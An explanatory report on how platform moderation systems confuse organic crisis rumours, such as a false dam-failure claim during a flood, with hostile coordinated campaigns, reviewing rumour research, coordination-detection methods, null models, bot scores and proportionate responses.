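# Proportionality errors when automated moderation treats organic rumour as a hostile campaign

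## Rumours, hostile campaigns and proportionate responses

Some of the moderation software that social media platforms use is designed to detect organised manipulation, in which a group works together under false identities to sway public opinion. It mainly looks for many accounts posting the same claim or link within minutes of each other. Ordinary people produce the same pattern without coordinating during a flood, a shooting or a disputed election, when thousands of them pass on an unconfirmed claim because it matters to them and nobody in authority has yet said whether it is right. A platform that trusts the software can then mistake worried residents for hostile agents and treat them accordingly.

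Platforms can also err in the opposite direction. Organised operators do exploit crises, and a platform that attributes every burst of identical posts to public anxiety will leave some of those operators in place. Moderators have to distinguish rumours from campaigns quickly and with little evidence, then choose a response that would still be tolerable if their first guess turned out wrong.

### Rumour as improvised news

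Researchers use "rumour" for unconfirmed accounts that may be true or false, although in everyday speech the word usually means a false story. In *Improvised News* (1966), the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani studied how people caught in a crisis work out what is going on. He gave his plainest definition of rumour in an encyclopedia entry, *Rumor*, as a description, forecast or explanation of events that takes shape mostly in informal encounters and that a good part of the interested public takes seriously, though no authoritative source has confirmed it. *Could This Be True?* (Starbird, Spiro and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the main scholarly definitions and found none that required falsehood. An organic rumour is one that people pass on of their own accord, usually to make sense of an uncertain event.

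Shibutani concluded that people without news pool what they know and settle on the account that seems most plausible. He was arguing against an older view that a rumour is a message that decays as it passes down a chain of people. Laboratory experiments support the older view, since each teller shortens the account and loses accuracy. Field studies support it less clearly. Among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, one researcher found that many reports grew more accurate as they spread, because the men checked them and dropped the details that officers denied. Kate Starbird's group at the University of Washington calls this pooling of information collective sense-making. Prochaska, Vera and colleagues (2024), in *Misleading Ourselves*, stress its weak point, that a plausible account can be inaccurate.

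Rumours multiply when official information is late, and Shibutani explained this almost as a matter of supply and demand. People need news to decide what to do, and when the authorities and the press supply too little, people get the rest from each other. In the 1940s, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had already put the conditions for rumour into a formula, R ∼ i × a, in which the amount of rumour R rises with the importance i of the subject to the people concerned, multiplied by the ambiguity a of the evidence. Because the factors multiply, an ambiguous subject that nobody cares about produces no rumour, and neither does an important one on which the facts are plain. Shibutani noted that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship, so the formula is better read as a statement of what matters than as a law. Officials can do little about importance while a river is rising,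 but they control much of the ambiguity, which stays high as long as they publish nothing.

In Shibutani's account, censorship has a similar effect to silence. People who know that someone is suppressing news want unofficial news more, which is a reason not to fight a rumour by deleting it.

People also feel a moral pressure to share rumours. In a 2020 review for the Social Science Research Council, Starbird and colleagues point out that people in a crisis see a risk in keeping quiet, and that the risk is often real. If someone withholds a true flood warning, a neighbour may drown. After the floods of 1955, a rumour about a failing dam led people to flee Port Jervis, New York. Shibutani reports that most residents turned first to friends and relatives, but some took it upon themselves to warn anyone within range. New channels between strangers formed overnight without an organiser.

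People can do all this without being told to copy one another. *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) retells an episode from 1954, when residents of Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their car windscreens. People in neighbouring towns looked and found pits too. Within a week people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were reporting damage, and many suspected fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. A graph of who reported what, and when, would have looked strikingly coordinated, but people had only begun to look at their windscreens and noticed dings they had overlooked before.

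The wording of posts does not identify sincere sharers either, because most people who pass on a rumour express no doubt about it. Starbird and colleagues coded tweets about six rumours from the Boston Marathon bombings of 2013 and the Sydney café siege of 2014, and counted those that expressed any doubt. The share was 2 per cent of 3,146 tweets for a story about a man who had planned to propose to his girlfriend, and 43 per cent of 3,568 for a "false flag" story about the bombing, the highest of the six.

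Organic rumours can still do serious harm. After the Boston Marathon bombings, for example, online crowds identified innocent people as suspects. The term "rumour" describes how a claim arose and doesn't indicate how dangerous it is.

### Influence operations and the question of identity

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. For instance, Soviet intelligence ran an international campaign in the 1980s to persuade people that HIV was an American bioweapon. A hostile campaign is an influence operation run against the public it targets.

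Concealment is central to that definition, but some definitions omit it. Facebook's 2021 *Threat Report* applied the term to any joint attempt to "manipulate or corrupt public debate" for a strategic aim. In *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, a 2021 article in the Columbia Journalism Review, Mathew Ingram objected that plenty of ordinary activity in private groups would fit that description. Election campaigns routinely enlist supporters to coordinate their posts.

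The company, now Meta, bases enforcement on a narrower category, coordinated inauthentic behaviour. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, written in 2019 by Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, describes it as groups of accounts and pages working together to deceive people about who they are and what they are doing. Gleicher wrote that most of what such groups post is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if genuine audiences shared it. His team therefore acted on behaviour rather than content.

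Meta has since changed the wording. Under the current text of its *Inauthentic behaviour* policy, the category covers particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version, recorded in the change log of *Inauthentic Behavior*, the American edition of the same page, also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has dropped that condition and has removed deception about the popularity of content from its general list of forbidden deceptions, which now centres on identity and origin.

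Someone who posts a false claim under their own name, believing it, falls outside every one of these versions, even if ten thousand others post it too. But software detects coordination far more easily than deception. Establishing that an account's owner is not who they pretend to be usually takes an investigator, and Facebook has conceded that expert investigations are hard to scale. Detection methods therefore struggle to separate legitimate activism from manipulation, as Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026) describe in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*. Many of the errors in this field arise because the definition depends on deception while the first alarm depends on coordination.

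A definition based on identity also misses harm done through genuine accounts. Ingram cites a leaked internal document about the "Stop the Steal" movement, in which Facebook staff argued that the emphasis on fake accounts had kept the company from acting against real people before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

Some waves of posts contain both kinds of sharer. On election day in 2022, faulty tabulating machines in Maricopa County, Arizona, rejected ballots. Voters posted true accounts of rejected ballots and long queues, and much of the online audience read them as proof of deliberate fraud. Prochaska and colleagues trace that reading partly to influencers and politicians who had spent two years claiming that elections were stolen, a process they call manipulated sense-making. Like Shibutani's soldiers, the voters were trying to make sense of events together, but they had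 worse information to work with. A moderator who has to give the whole wave a single label will misjudge some of the people posting.

### The response ladder and the proportionality test

Platforms and governments can rank their possible responses by how restrictive they are. The least restrictive is to do nothing, followed by adding a correction or label, which gives readers more information without removing any. Next is showing the post to fewer people, and then removing it. The most restrictive responses target people, starting with banning an account, then taking down a whole network, and finally publicly naming a culprit.

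Doing nothing can be a reasonable response to a rumour. Spiro and Starbird advise officials that denying a rumour that is likely to die out may not be worth the attention the denial would bring, but that a harmful false rumour with a high potential to spread is worth correcting early.

In Gleicher's 2019 scheme, the category of activity determines how severe the response is. For ordinary spam and fake engagement, the company might use warnings, temporary restrictions, down-ranking or removal. For a domestic campaign that relied on fake accounts, it would remove every account directly involved, including authentic ones. For a campaign by a foreign actor or a government, it would remove everything on the platform connected to the operation and the people behind it, and announce the removal immediately. The current policy is more lenient where operators have taken over or targeted a genuine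 community, since Meta may remove the operators and let the uninvolved people stay.

Proportionality is a test for whether a measure sits on the right rung. Courts in many countries apply it when a state restricts a right, and its exact form varies. A common version has three parts:

1. The measure serves a legitimate aim.
2. It restricts no more than that aim needs.
3. It costs less than it protects.

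The second and third parts are easy to confuse. A ban may pass the second part because it is the mildest measure that would stop a post from spreading, yet fail the third because the post was doing very little harm.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that the large platforms now reason roughly in terms of proportionality, whether or not they use the word. She writes that in their early years they treated speech in the American constitutional manner, post by post and category by category, but now they write rules that weigh speech against safety, privacy and other interests. She also argues that any rule applied to so many posts will sometimes produce errors, so a platform can only choose which kind of error to prefer and what rate of error is reasonable.

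Douek's example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020, which was meant to stop profiteers. Within a month, Facebook's automated systems were blocking volunteers who sewed masks for hospital staff, while some scammers' advertisements continued to run. A stricter setting would have blocked more scammers but also more volunteers, and a looser one would have blocked fewer of both. She also observes that platforms deliberately accepted a higher error rate during the pandemic because they judged that moderating badly would do less harm than not moderating.

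That judgment may have been right, but the argument does not settle which error is worse in a given crisis. It is also little comfort to people who are wrongly moderated, even if the overall error rate is acceptable. The argument only helps if somebody counts the errors, and Giglietto and colleagues list the opacity of platform enforcement among the field's standing problems.

### Wrong category, wrong measure

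The term "overreaction" covers two different errors. A moderator may mistake a rumour for a hostile campaign, or may understand the situation correctly and still respond too severely.

A response can be disproportionate even when a platform classifies the content correctly. In 2021 Facebook removed a comment in which a supporter of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". The removal complied with Facebook's bullying rule, but the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, ordered the comment restored and held that the rule restricted speech disproportionately. The response to a real hostile network can also be excessive, for example if a government blocks a whole platform because of a few dozen fake accounts with few readers.

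Misclassifying a rumour as a hostile campaign tends to lead to a disproportionate response, because the classification determines what the response is meant to achieve. Taking down a network makes sense when an operator would otherwise return with a new claim. But if people are sharing a rumour that a dam is unsafe, and will stop once an engineer tells them it is sound, there is no operator to stop and a correction would be enough. A moderator can apply all three parts of the proportionality test carefully and still reach a bad answer, because they have weighed the ban against a threat that does not exist.

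Authorities also have a motive to call a rumour hostile even when it isn't. Shibutani observed that denials, threats of prosecution and appeals for public help mostly fail against rumours. The one method that seemed to work was convincing people that the enemy has a powerful propaganda machine, because they could then dismiss any inconvenient report as propaganda. But a false label harms authorities when the public finds out. Spiro and Starbird warn that responders lose credibility when they misjudge accuracy or intent, and they favour the word "rumour" partly because responders can use it, and act, before they know either.

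### A false report about a dam

In an invented case, a river is rising in a valley below a dam after three days of rain. Late in the evening a resident hears a roar upstream, films the brown water in her street and posts the clip with the words "the dam has gone". The dam is intact, and the water has come off the hills. The dam's operator publishes nothing for two hours, and in that time thousands of residents share the clip or repeat her words.

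Real events have come close to this. In August 2026 a video of a flooded road near Ma'anshan, in eastern China, circulated with a caption claiming that two reservoirs above the town had burst. According to Qianlong's *网传安徽马鞍山“两座水库溃坝”不实* (2026), a notice on a Beijing news site, local officials found that no dam had failed and explained that heavy rain had run down off the hills, without accusing anyone. In the same month the Indian state of Assam denied a viral advisory that blamed its floods on opened dam gates in Bhutan. IANS's *Assam govt debunks claims of Bhutan Dam water release behind floods* (2026) reports that a Bhutanese plant had flushed its reservoir, on schedule, on July 21. Officials said this had nothing to do with the rising rivers, but it gave the claim some basis in fact.

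In the invented valley, the platform's detector first registers thousands of accounts posting the same clip and the same four words within minutes of each other, many of them in groups created later that day. A hostile campaign looks like this from the outside, but the Port Jervis rumour would have looked the same.

The system raises an alarm when a score exceeds a set threshold. The platform's engineers set that threshold on ordinary days, when few unconnected people post identical sentences at midnight. On this night many residents score above it, and how many of them the platform wrongly flags depends on how rare real operations are.

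Attribution is the judgment about who runs a set of accounts and on whose behalf. Suppose a clip spreads during a storm, claiming that a valley's dam is failing. An analyst working quickly at one in the morning sees that some of the accounts sharing it are abroad and that a foreign state broadcaster has picked up the story. Meta's policy defines foreign interference partly by the operators' location outside the country whose public they target. Emigrants with parents in the valley meet that part of the definition but none of the rest, and the analyst has to notice this. If instead thirty accounts with invented local names had posted the clip first, to send families onto flooded roads, dismissing it as rumour would be the serious mistake. Residents would learn by morning that the dam had held, but the thirty accounts would still be active and could be used again in the next storm.

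Platforms have to choose a response before anyone is sure of the facts, including whether the dam is safe. If it were failing, deleting posts would remove warnings. Labelling posts "unconfirmed" and linking to the operator's page does little harm whatever the facts turn out to be, while a takedown with a public accusation is right under only one version of events.

Finally, the woman who posted the clip appeals her suspension. Some days later a reviewer agrees that she is a real person who made a mistake, and restores her account. By then the water has gone down, and she has spent the flood unable to reach her neighbours through the platform. The threshold that led to her suspension remains unchanged. For this reason, Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting errors one at a time is not enough, and that regulators should look to the decisions made upstream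 of any single case.

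## Detecting groups of accounts that act together

Most software that searches for organised manipulation compares accounts with one another, because a well-made fake account looks ordinary on its own. An operator can give fifty accounts believable names and histories, but they must push the same material to have any effect, and comparing them can reveal this. Researchers record such comparisons in a coordination network, a graph in which each point is an account and a line joins two accounts that did the same thing, such as sharing a link, at nearly the same time. The two accounts need not follow each other or have ever communicated.

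### The standard method

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the approach in general form and tried it on five campaigns on Twitter, in settings that included US elections, the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency manipulation. They needed no list of known culprits, since they looked only for accounts whose behaviour was too alike. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, later surveyed 122 papers and found that the network methods among them go through the same steps:

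1. The analyst selects accounts, often the most active ones or everyone who used certain keywords.
2. The analyst chooses an action, most often reposting the same post, and the software links accounts that did it. Each link has a weight, which may be a count of shared items or a similarity score.
3. The software drops weak links. It may discard those below a minimum weight, count only actions that fall within the same short stretch of time (the time window), or do both.
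4. An algorithm divides what remains into clusters of accounts with closer links to one another than to the rest.

The usual similarity score treats each account as a list of the items it shared. It gives more weight to items that few accounts shared, then rates how closely two lists match from 0 to 1. Some researchers compare images or wording in the same way.

Someone has to choose the settings at each step, and there are no agreed values. Mannocci's survey lists time windows from one second to eleven days and describes the minimum weights as mostly arbitrary.

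In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 4.5 million tweets by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from the ten weeks after October 7, 2023. They linked accounts that reposted the same people or used the same hashtags, links, words or images, and kept only the most similar 0.001 per cent of pairs. This left 11 groups with 541 accounts in total. They then checked the claims in 191 posts that the groups had amplified heavily. Twelve were misleading, all from three of the groups. The other groups were mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals, and Elmas and colleagues warn against treating all coordinated activity as equally harmful.

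Their filter also has a weakness that matters in a crisis. It ranks pairs by similarity and keeps a fixed fraction from the top without testing for coordination, so it will always keep some pairs, even if nobody coordinated.

### What a flood does to the method

Suppose that 6,000 residents of the flooded valley share one warning, evenly over an hour, and that the software links any two accounts that share it within a minute of each other. A hundred residents post each minute, so the software links a typical resident by chance to about 200 others, 100 who posted in the minute before and 100 in the minute after. That makes roughly 600,000 links in all. Residents who posted at 10:00 and 10:50 are also connected indirectly, through those who posted in between, so an algorithm that treats all connected accounts as one group will report a network of 6,000.

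Engineers usually require two accounts to coincide more than once, because a single coincidence can happen by chance. That works well on a quiet day, but on the night of a flood, people share a warning, a map of closed roads, the address of a shelter and several videos of the river. If each resident shares the same ten items, each at a random moment within that item's hour, a typical resident still coincides at least twice with about 250 others and at least three times with about 20. Shortening the window to ten seconds helps, but each resident still coincides by chance with about 33 others on a single item. These figures are low because people actually rush to post in the first minutes after an alert.

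Giving less weight to popular items does not solve the problem either. If two accounts were opened that evening and shared only the same ten items of flood news, they match perfectly whatever weight each item carries. Mannocci and colleagues name people who pool information after a mass emergency as an example of harmless coordination, but nothing in the four steps separates them from anyone else.

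### Politicians mistaken for a campaign

*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) was among the first studies to measure how often this kind of mistake happens. Researchers had previously used coordination networks mostly to study campaigns that platforms had already removed. Vargas's team wanted to know whether the networks could also be used to detect campaigns that had not yet been identified.

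They took ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states and, for comparison, four ordinary communities: British MPs, members of the US Congress, security researchers and random users. For each community they built six networks a day, based on actions such as posting the same text, hashtag or link. They used a one-minute window for all but simple retweets within the community. They summarised each network in seven numbers, such as its number of accounts and the average number of links per account. They then trained a standard machine-learning classifier to tell campaigns from ordinary communities using the resulting 42 numbers.

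Two measures describe how well such a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to an operation, and recall is the share of the operation's items that the classifier finds. A classifier can score well on one while scoring badly on the other, so researchers often report F1, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 reaches 1 only if both are perfect, and a low value of either pulls it down.

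The classifier's F1 was 0.98 when it had already seen earlier activity from the same campaigns and communities, but at best 0.71 on new ones. Recall on the new ones was still 0.88, but precision fell to 0.60, so about four in ten alarms were for ordinary activity. That test had one campaign for every three ordinary communities. With one for every nine, precision on weekly data was 0.28. Platforms face new campaigns and communities all the time, and campaigns are far rarer there than one in ten, so 0.98 is a poor guide to how the method would perform in use.

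Vargas and colleagues then examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook ordinary communities for campaigns, and traced three of them to public events. Members of Congress reacted to the State of the Union address in February 2019 and to the president's declaration of a national emergency later that month, and British MPs marked Remembrance Sunday. On each occasion hundreds of politicians posted about the same thing at once, with many of the same hashtags and retweets. The researchers found no event that explained the other seven days, and most errors fell on scattered days outside the ten, so reactions to news explain only part of the problem.

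Politicians are an imperfect stand-in for flood victims because they have staff, schedule posts and really do coordinate with their parties. None of the four communities was a frightened crowd, though, and such a crowd would probably have been even harder to classify. Vargas's team concluded that the method was not ready for use because it would flag too much innocent activity. They proposed treating coordination as a spectrum, since forcing a choice between "campaign" and "not campaign" leads a platform to suspend legitimate accounts.

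### The length of the time window

Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested the time window on its own. Using data on 14 operations with known operators' accounts already labelled, they linked accounts that reposted the same post within the same window, and tried seven window lengths from ten seconds to a day.

Short windows gave the purest clusters. In windows of ten seconds or one minute, clusters made up mostly of operators often contained almost no one else. Such clusters appeared in more than 80 per cent of windows for the Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria operations, but almost never for the Armenian operation and one of the Venezuelan ones, whose accounts worked more slowly. Longer windows caught the slow operations but also drew in more ordinary users who had reposted the same things. Overlapping consecutive windows made hardly any difference.

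However, the purity figures make short windows look better than they are, because Panayiotou and colleagues calculated them only for windows that contained at least one cluster made up mostly of operators. This leaves out windows in which the software found only ordinary people, which would be most windows on the night of a flood. An operator can also evade a short window by waiting a few minutes between accounts.

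The density of a cluster is also a poor guide to who is in it. In the Egypt–UAE data, the largest one-minute clusters consisted almost entirely of operators, yet their members rarely had more than one repost in common within a window. A cluster with many repeated reposts may include many ordinary users. Moderators who review the densest clusters first are therefore not necessarily starting with the most suspicious ones.

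### Measuring chance

All these methods measure how alike accounts are, but a fair judgment also depends on how alike they would be without coordination. Analysts can estimate that baseline with a statistical null model and test the observed similarity against it. Mannocci and colleagues observe that the field lacks well-defined null models of this kind, though researchers have recently proposed several.

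*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that allows for how active each account is and how popular each item is. In effect, it randomly shuffles the record of who shared what, while keeping each account's number of shares and each item's popularity the same. The p-value for two accounts is the share of shuffles in which they are at least as similar as in the real record. A small p-value means that chance is a poor explanation for their similarity.

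In one example from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance produced such a match less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 per cent of the time for the more active pair, because people who post hundreds of hashtags end up sharing the popular ones. Any fixed cut-off would have treated the two pairs alike. Among roughly 800,000 linked pairs in a sample, fewer than 1 per cent had a p-value below 0.01, about what chance alone would produce.

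Silva and colleagues tested the approach on nine operations. On average, their best version ranked a random operator as more suspicious than a random ordinary account about 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The ranking was nearly perfect on the Cuban operation and a Venezuelan one, but worse than guessing on one of the Iranian operations. They also had to leave out accounts with little activity, which in the Chinese data removed 41,014 of 42,120 ordinary accounts and 575 of 699 operators. The same filter would spare most flood victims, who post a few times and stop, but also any fake account that does the same.

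The shuffling assumes that any account might have shared any item, so it allows for a warning being popular overall but not for its being popular in one valley. Neighbours share the same local news because they live in the same place, and their similarity can still look surprising under this null model.

### Four versions of chance

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, test pairs of accounts by the timing of their actions, without using a time window. For each item that both accounts acted on, the software measures how soon one account acted after the other and averages the gaps. It then redraws the timestamps at random a hundred times, keeping everything else the same, and counts how many of the random versions have an average gap at least as short as the real one. If none does, the p-value is 1/101. A standard formula combines the p-values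 for all the pair's shared items.

The software converts the result, p, into a score of −ln p − 1. The score averages 0 for unrelated pairs and rises as chance becomes a worse explanation. A pair with only one item in common can score at most 3.62, however close together they posted, so sharing a single warning has a limited effect.

Everything depends on how the software redraws the times, and the researchers compared four ways of doing it:

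- The uniform-modality model spreads each action evenly over the whole period in which anyone in the data performed that type of action.
- The uniform-account model spreads an account's actions over the period in which that account was active.
- The account-activity model keeps the date of each action and picks an hour according to the account's usual habits on that day of the week.
- The item-virality model picks from the times at which all accounts acted on the same item, so that if everyone shared something in the same hour, the random versions do too.

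When two residents share a flood warning five minutes apart, the estimated chance of such a close match depends heavily on the choice of model. The uniform-modality model puts it at about 1 in 26,000 if the data cover six months. The account-activity model puts it at about 1 in 100 if both people are normally online at any time in a sixteen-hour day. The item-virality model puts it at about 1 in 6 if everyone shares the warning within one hour.

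### The limits of detection

Once every pair of accounts has a score, the next step is to test whether a coordinated group stands out. The scores can be arranged in a square table with all the accounts listed along both sides. A group of k accounts among n then forms a k-by-k block of raised scores, but its rows and columns are scattered through the table, and nobody knows which they are. Statisticians call this the planted submatrix problem. Iannucci and colleagues adapted known results about it to work out how high the average score within the group must be for anyone to detect the block.

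Detecting a group of k accounts that act together among n accounts can be impossible, hard or easy, depending on the strength of the signal. It is impossible if the signal is so weak that every test's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 0.34, and easy if a fast test succeeds. Between the two, it is hard because an exhaustive search might succeed but would have to check every possible group of k accounts, which no computer can do when n is large. For small groups, detection is impossible below a signal of about √(2 ln(n/k)/(k−1)) and easy above about √n/(k−1).

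If 30 of 6,000 accounts are fake and act together, detecting them is impossible below a signal of about 0.60 and easy above about 2.67, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.025 for each pair of fakes. If 300 are fake, detection becomes easy at about 0.09. A small group has to coordinate very conspicuously to be detected, because there are so many possible groups of 30 that some will look coordinated by chance. A large group can be detected even when its coordination is much less obvious.

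In theory, if a group coordinates equally in M independent types of action, such as hashtags, links and reposts, combining the evidence lowers every threshold by a factor of √M. The gain was smaller in the real data, where the average pair of accounts had only 1.34 types of action in common and different parts of an operation tended to specialise in different types.

Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, describe a related choice. Software can flag accounts that coordinate in any one type of action, as Elmas's team did, or only those that coordinate in every type, which finds just the most tightly coordinated groups. The first approach flags more accounts, and in a crisis these will include more bystanders.

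### Results on 26 known operations

Iannucci's team applied these methods to 26 operations that platforms had identified, with ordinary accounts for comparison. They analysed each operation separately for seven types of action, then with all types pooled. They then classified each of the 199 resulting cases by regime.

| Null model | Cases rated easy | Score of ordinary pairs (median) | Score of operators' pairs (mean) |
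|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 84% | 0.055 | 3.43 |
| Uniform-account | 81% | 0.021 | 2.57 |
| Account-activity | 54% | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| Item-virality | 36% | −0.002 | 0.37 |

The share of easy cases falls from 84 to 36 per cent once the null model allows for items going viral. Part of this drop comes from incomplete data rather than from correcting for popularity mistaken for coordination. The data contain only a sample of ordinary accounts, so many links and posts have just two sharers. For these items, the item-virality model can only redraw the times from the same two sharers, so nothing looks unusual. The model detected no signal at all in half the cases. A platform can see everyone who shared an item, so it would not have this problem, and its share of easy cases might be higher.

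The table also shows a trade-off between fairness and sensitivity in the null models. A fair model gives ordinary pairs an average score of 0, since they are not coordinating. The item-virality and account-activity models come close to that, but they also count much of what the operators did as normal. The two uniform models separate operators from everyone else much more sharply, but they treat ordinary daily rhythms and reactions to news as slightly suspicious.

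A small upward bias in each pair's score can produce a large error when there are many pairs. Among 6,000 accounts there are about 18 million pairs, and one of the fast tests adds up all their scores. If ordinary pairs average 0.055 instead of 0, the total is more than 200 standard deviations above its expected value under the test's assumptions about an uncoordinated crowd. Even an average of 0.005 puts the total about 20 standard deviations too high, so the test can wrongly identify an ordinary crowd as coordinated with near certainty.

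Accounting for virality is therefore essential in a flood, but it can hide coordination. If fake accounts post at the height of a genuine rumour, at the same pace as everyone else, the item-virality model cannot identify them by their timing. None of the four models accounts for both an account's habits and an item's popularity. The researchers say that a joint model could, but that it might also attribute real coordination to those factors.

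### Dense clusters almost everywhere

Analysts often take a dense cluster in a coordination network as a sign that they have found an operation. Iannucci's team tested this on 199 cases by having an algorithm extract the densest group it could find in each, then repeating the search with shuffled scores. Depending on the null model, the original group was significantly denser than the shuffled ones in 181 to 192 cases. These included nearly all the cases in which detection was supposed to be impossible, where the groups had almost no overlap with the operation (typical F1 of 0.00).

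With all types of action pooled, the study's best method returned groups made up mostly of ordinary accounts. Operators were only 4 to 22 per cent of a typical group, depending on the null model. The members of a dense cluster did act alike, but that is not evidence that they coordinated.

One reason may be that the theory assumes scores are independent, so that high scores between A and B and between B and C don't make a high score between A and C more likely. With timing, that assumption is often false. Suppose a hundred residents of the valley share the warning in the same minute. Each posted close in time to all the others, so they form a dense block, and even under the item-virality model their average score with one another would be higher than the 2.67 that makes thirty fakes easy to find. More shared items would weaken the effect, but there may not be many on the first night of a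 rumour.

In cases where the theory predicted easy detection, the method did better than earlier ones, with a median F1 of 0.39 to 0.48. But it found only about a third of the operators in a typical case, even though the researchers supplied the total number, which a platform would not know.

It is unclear why the crudest null models did best at recovering known operations. The operators in these data made little effort to match the timing of ordinary users, perhaps because platforms caught only the careless ones and better-hidden operations are missing from the list of known cases. The choice of comparison accounts may also have helped these models, since the data include at most 100 posts from each account on the relevant dates. A uniform model that works well here might do much worse against a careful operator, or on a crowd whose members are all active at once.

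### An alliance that disappeared

The other way to measure chance is to look at real people who were not coordinating. A disagreement about state operations shows the difference this makes.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) examined 84,262 accounts that Twitter had linked to 23 state-backed operations in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*. They found that accounts from different countries retweeted, mentioned and replied to each other, and concluded that thirteen states were engaged in "intentional, strategic interaction". They studied in detail the interaction between Cuba and Venezuela and between Russia and Iran.

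Wang and colleagues' conclusion rested on the openly stated assumption that every interaction between two state-linked accounts was part of a coordinated operation. Such interactions were rare. For instance, 6,649 of the Cuban accounts' 4.8 million tweets were interactions with accounts from another state's operation. Accounts that post about Latin American politics all day will sometimes interact without any agreement between governments. Wang and colleagues could not tell how often this happened because they did not compare the rate with that of ordinary accounts discussing the same subjects.

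In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) compared the operators of 26 campaigns with ordinary accounts that had posted on the same topics in the same period. For each pair of states, they tested whether the operators interacted with or resembled each other more than the corresponding ordinary users did. They looked at retweets and replies, as well as shared links, hashtags, wording and very fast retweets.

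None of 197 statistical tests against ordinary users showed a significant connection between states, although some pairs looked connected when the operators' activity was added up by country. For Egypt and the UAE with Qatar, which looked connected, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, so the difference was well within what chance would produce.

This does not prove that the states never worked together. The test compares whole distributions, so it could miss a handful of colluding accounts among hundreds of others. Pantè and colleagues add that they had comparison data for only some of the known operations, and that choosing ordinary users by hashtag can produce a group that is too broad or too narrow. But by comparing the operations with what ordinary users were doing at the same time, they removed the grounds for the original claim.

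The right comparison group for people sharing a rumour about a dam would be other people in the valley who were sharing other news about the flood on the same night. If a platform instead compares them with its users on an ordinary day, nearly everyone in the valley will look like part of a coordinated operation.

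## Judging single accounts and single messages

Platforms also check accounts and posts one at a time. This takes fewer resources than comparing accounts with one another, and it can happen within seconds, before there is any group to detect. A resident who posts the flood clip may go through several of these checks before an analyst has mapped any coordination network. Each check uses different evidence, so each tends to flag different innocent people.

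### Bot scores

For years the best-known check on single accounts was Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It scored Twitter accounts by how closely they resembled automated accounts, or bots. The developers collected accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans and described each one with more than a thousand numbers, covering such things as how often and at what hours it posted, whom it followed and which words it used. A machine-learning program then found the combinations of numbers that best separated the two groups and used them to score new accounts.

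The score therefore measured how closely an account resembled the bots in the training data, and some real people resemble them. Graphika, a company that sells analysis of online networks, reports in *(Don’t) Blame it on the Bots* (2025) that when researchers tested the tool on known accounts, it classified about half the members of the US Congress and 18 per cent of Reuters journalists as bots. Members of both professions post often, share many links and sometimes schedule their posts. The report also cites fans of Korean pop music, who posted more than 6 billion tweets in 2019. That volume looks automated, but real fans wrote the tweets and used the same habits to organise.

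Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, collected Botometer scores over three months for 4,134 English- and German-language accounts already known to be bots or humans. The scores were imprecise, especially in German, and they changed over time, so the same account could be classed as a bot in one month and as a human in another. Even with a cautious cut-off, some humans were classed as bots and some bots as humans. Many social scientists had been mistaking people for bots without knowing it.

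Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, manually inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as malicious bots and found no malicious bots among them. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to people who used Twitter in ordinary ways. A well-made fake is designed to pass manual inspection, so the result does not prove that Twitter had no such bots. But it does mean that most of the accounts in the published counts were not malicious bots.

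Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Botometer's public version has since relied on scores it calculated before then. Researchers had already begun to shift their attention from individual accounts to the coordination between them. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) explains that they did so because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with accounts run by people.

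Automation is a poor indicator of deception, since a useful bot might publish the height of a river every ten minutes and a paid operator can deceive people with messages typed by hand.

Some of the old signals are still given to analysts as informal advice. Graphika lists a high ratio of reposts to original posts, frequent changes of username and regular posting at odd hours, as when an account that claims to be American posts at about 4 a.m. every day. It adds that these signs cannot reliably identify a fake account by themselves. On the night of a flood, many real residents are also awake at 4 a.m. and reposting warnings.

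### Speed rules and the No Kings suspension

A speed rule is simpler than a bot score and needs no training data. The software counts how often an account does something in a given period, such as posting, following or opening pages, and blocks or suspends the account if the count is too high. The coordination networks use a different signal, the timing between accounts. Platforms need speed rules because spammers and people who copy data in bulk work much faster than ordinary users. The rule does not depend on what the user is posting or why.

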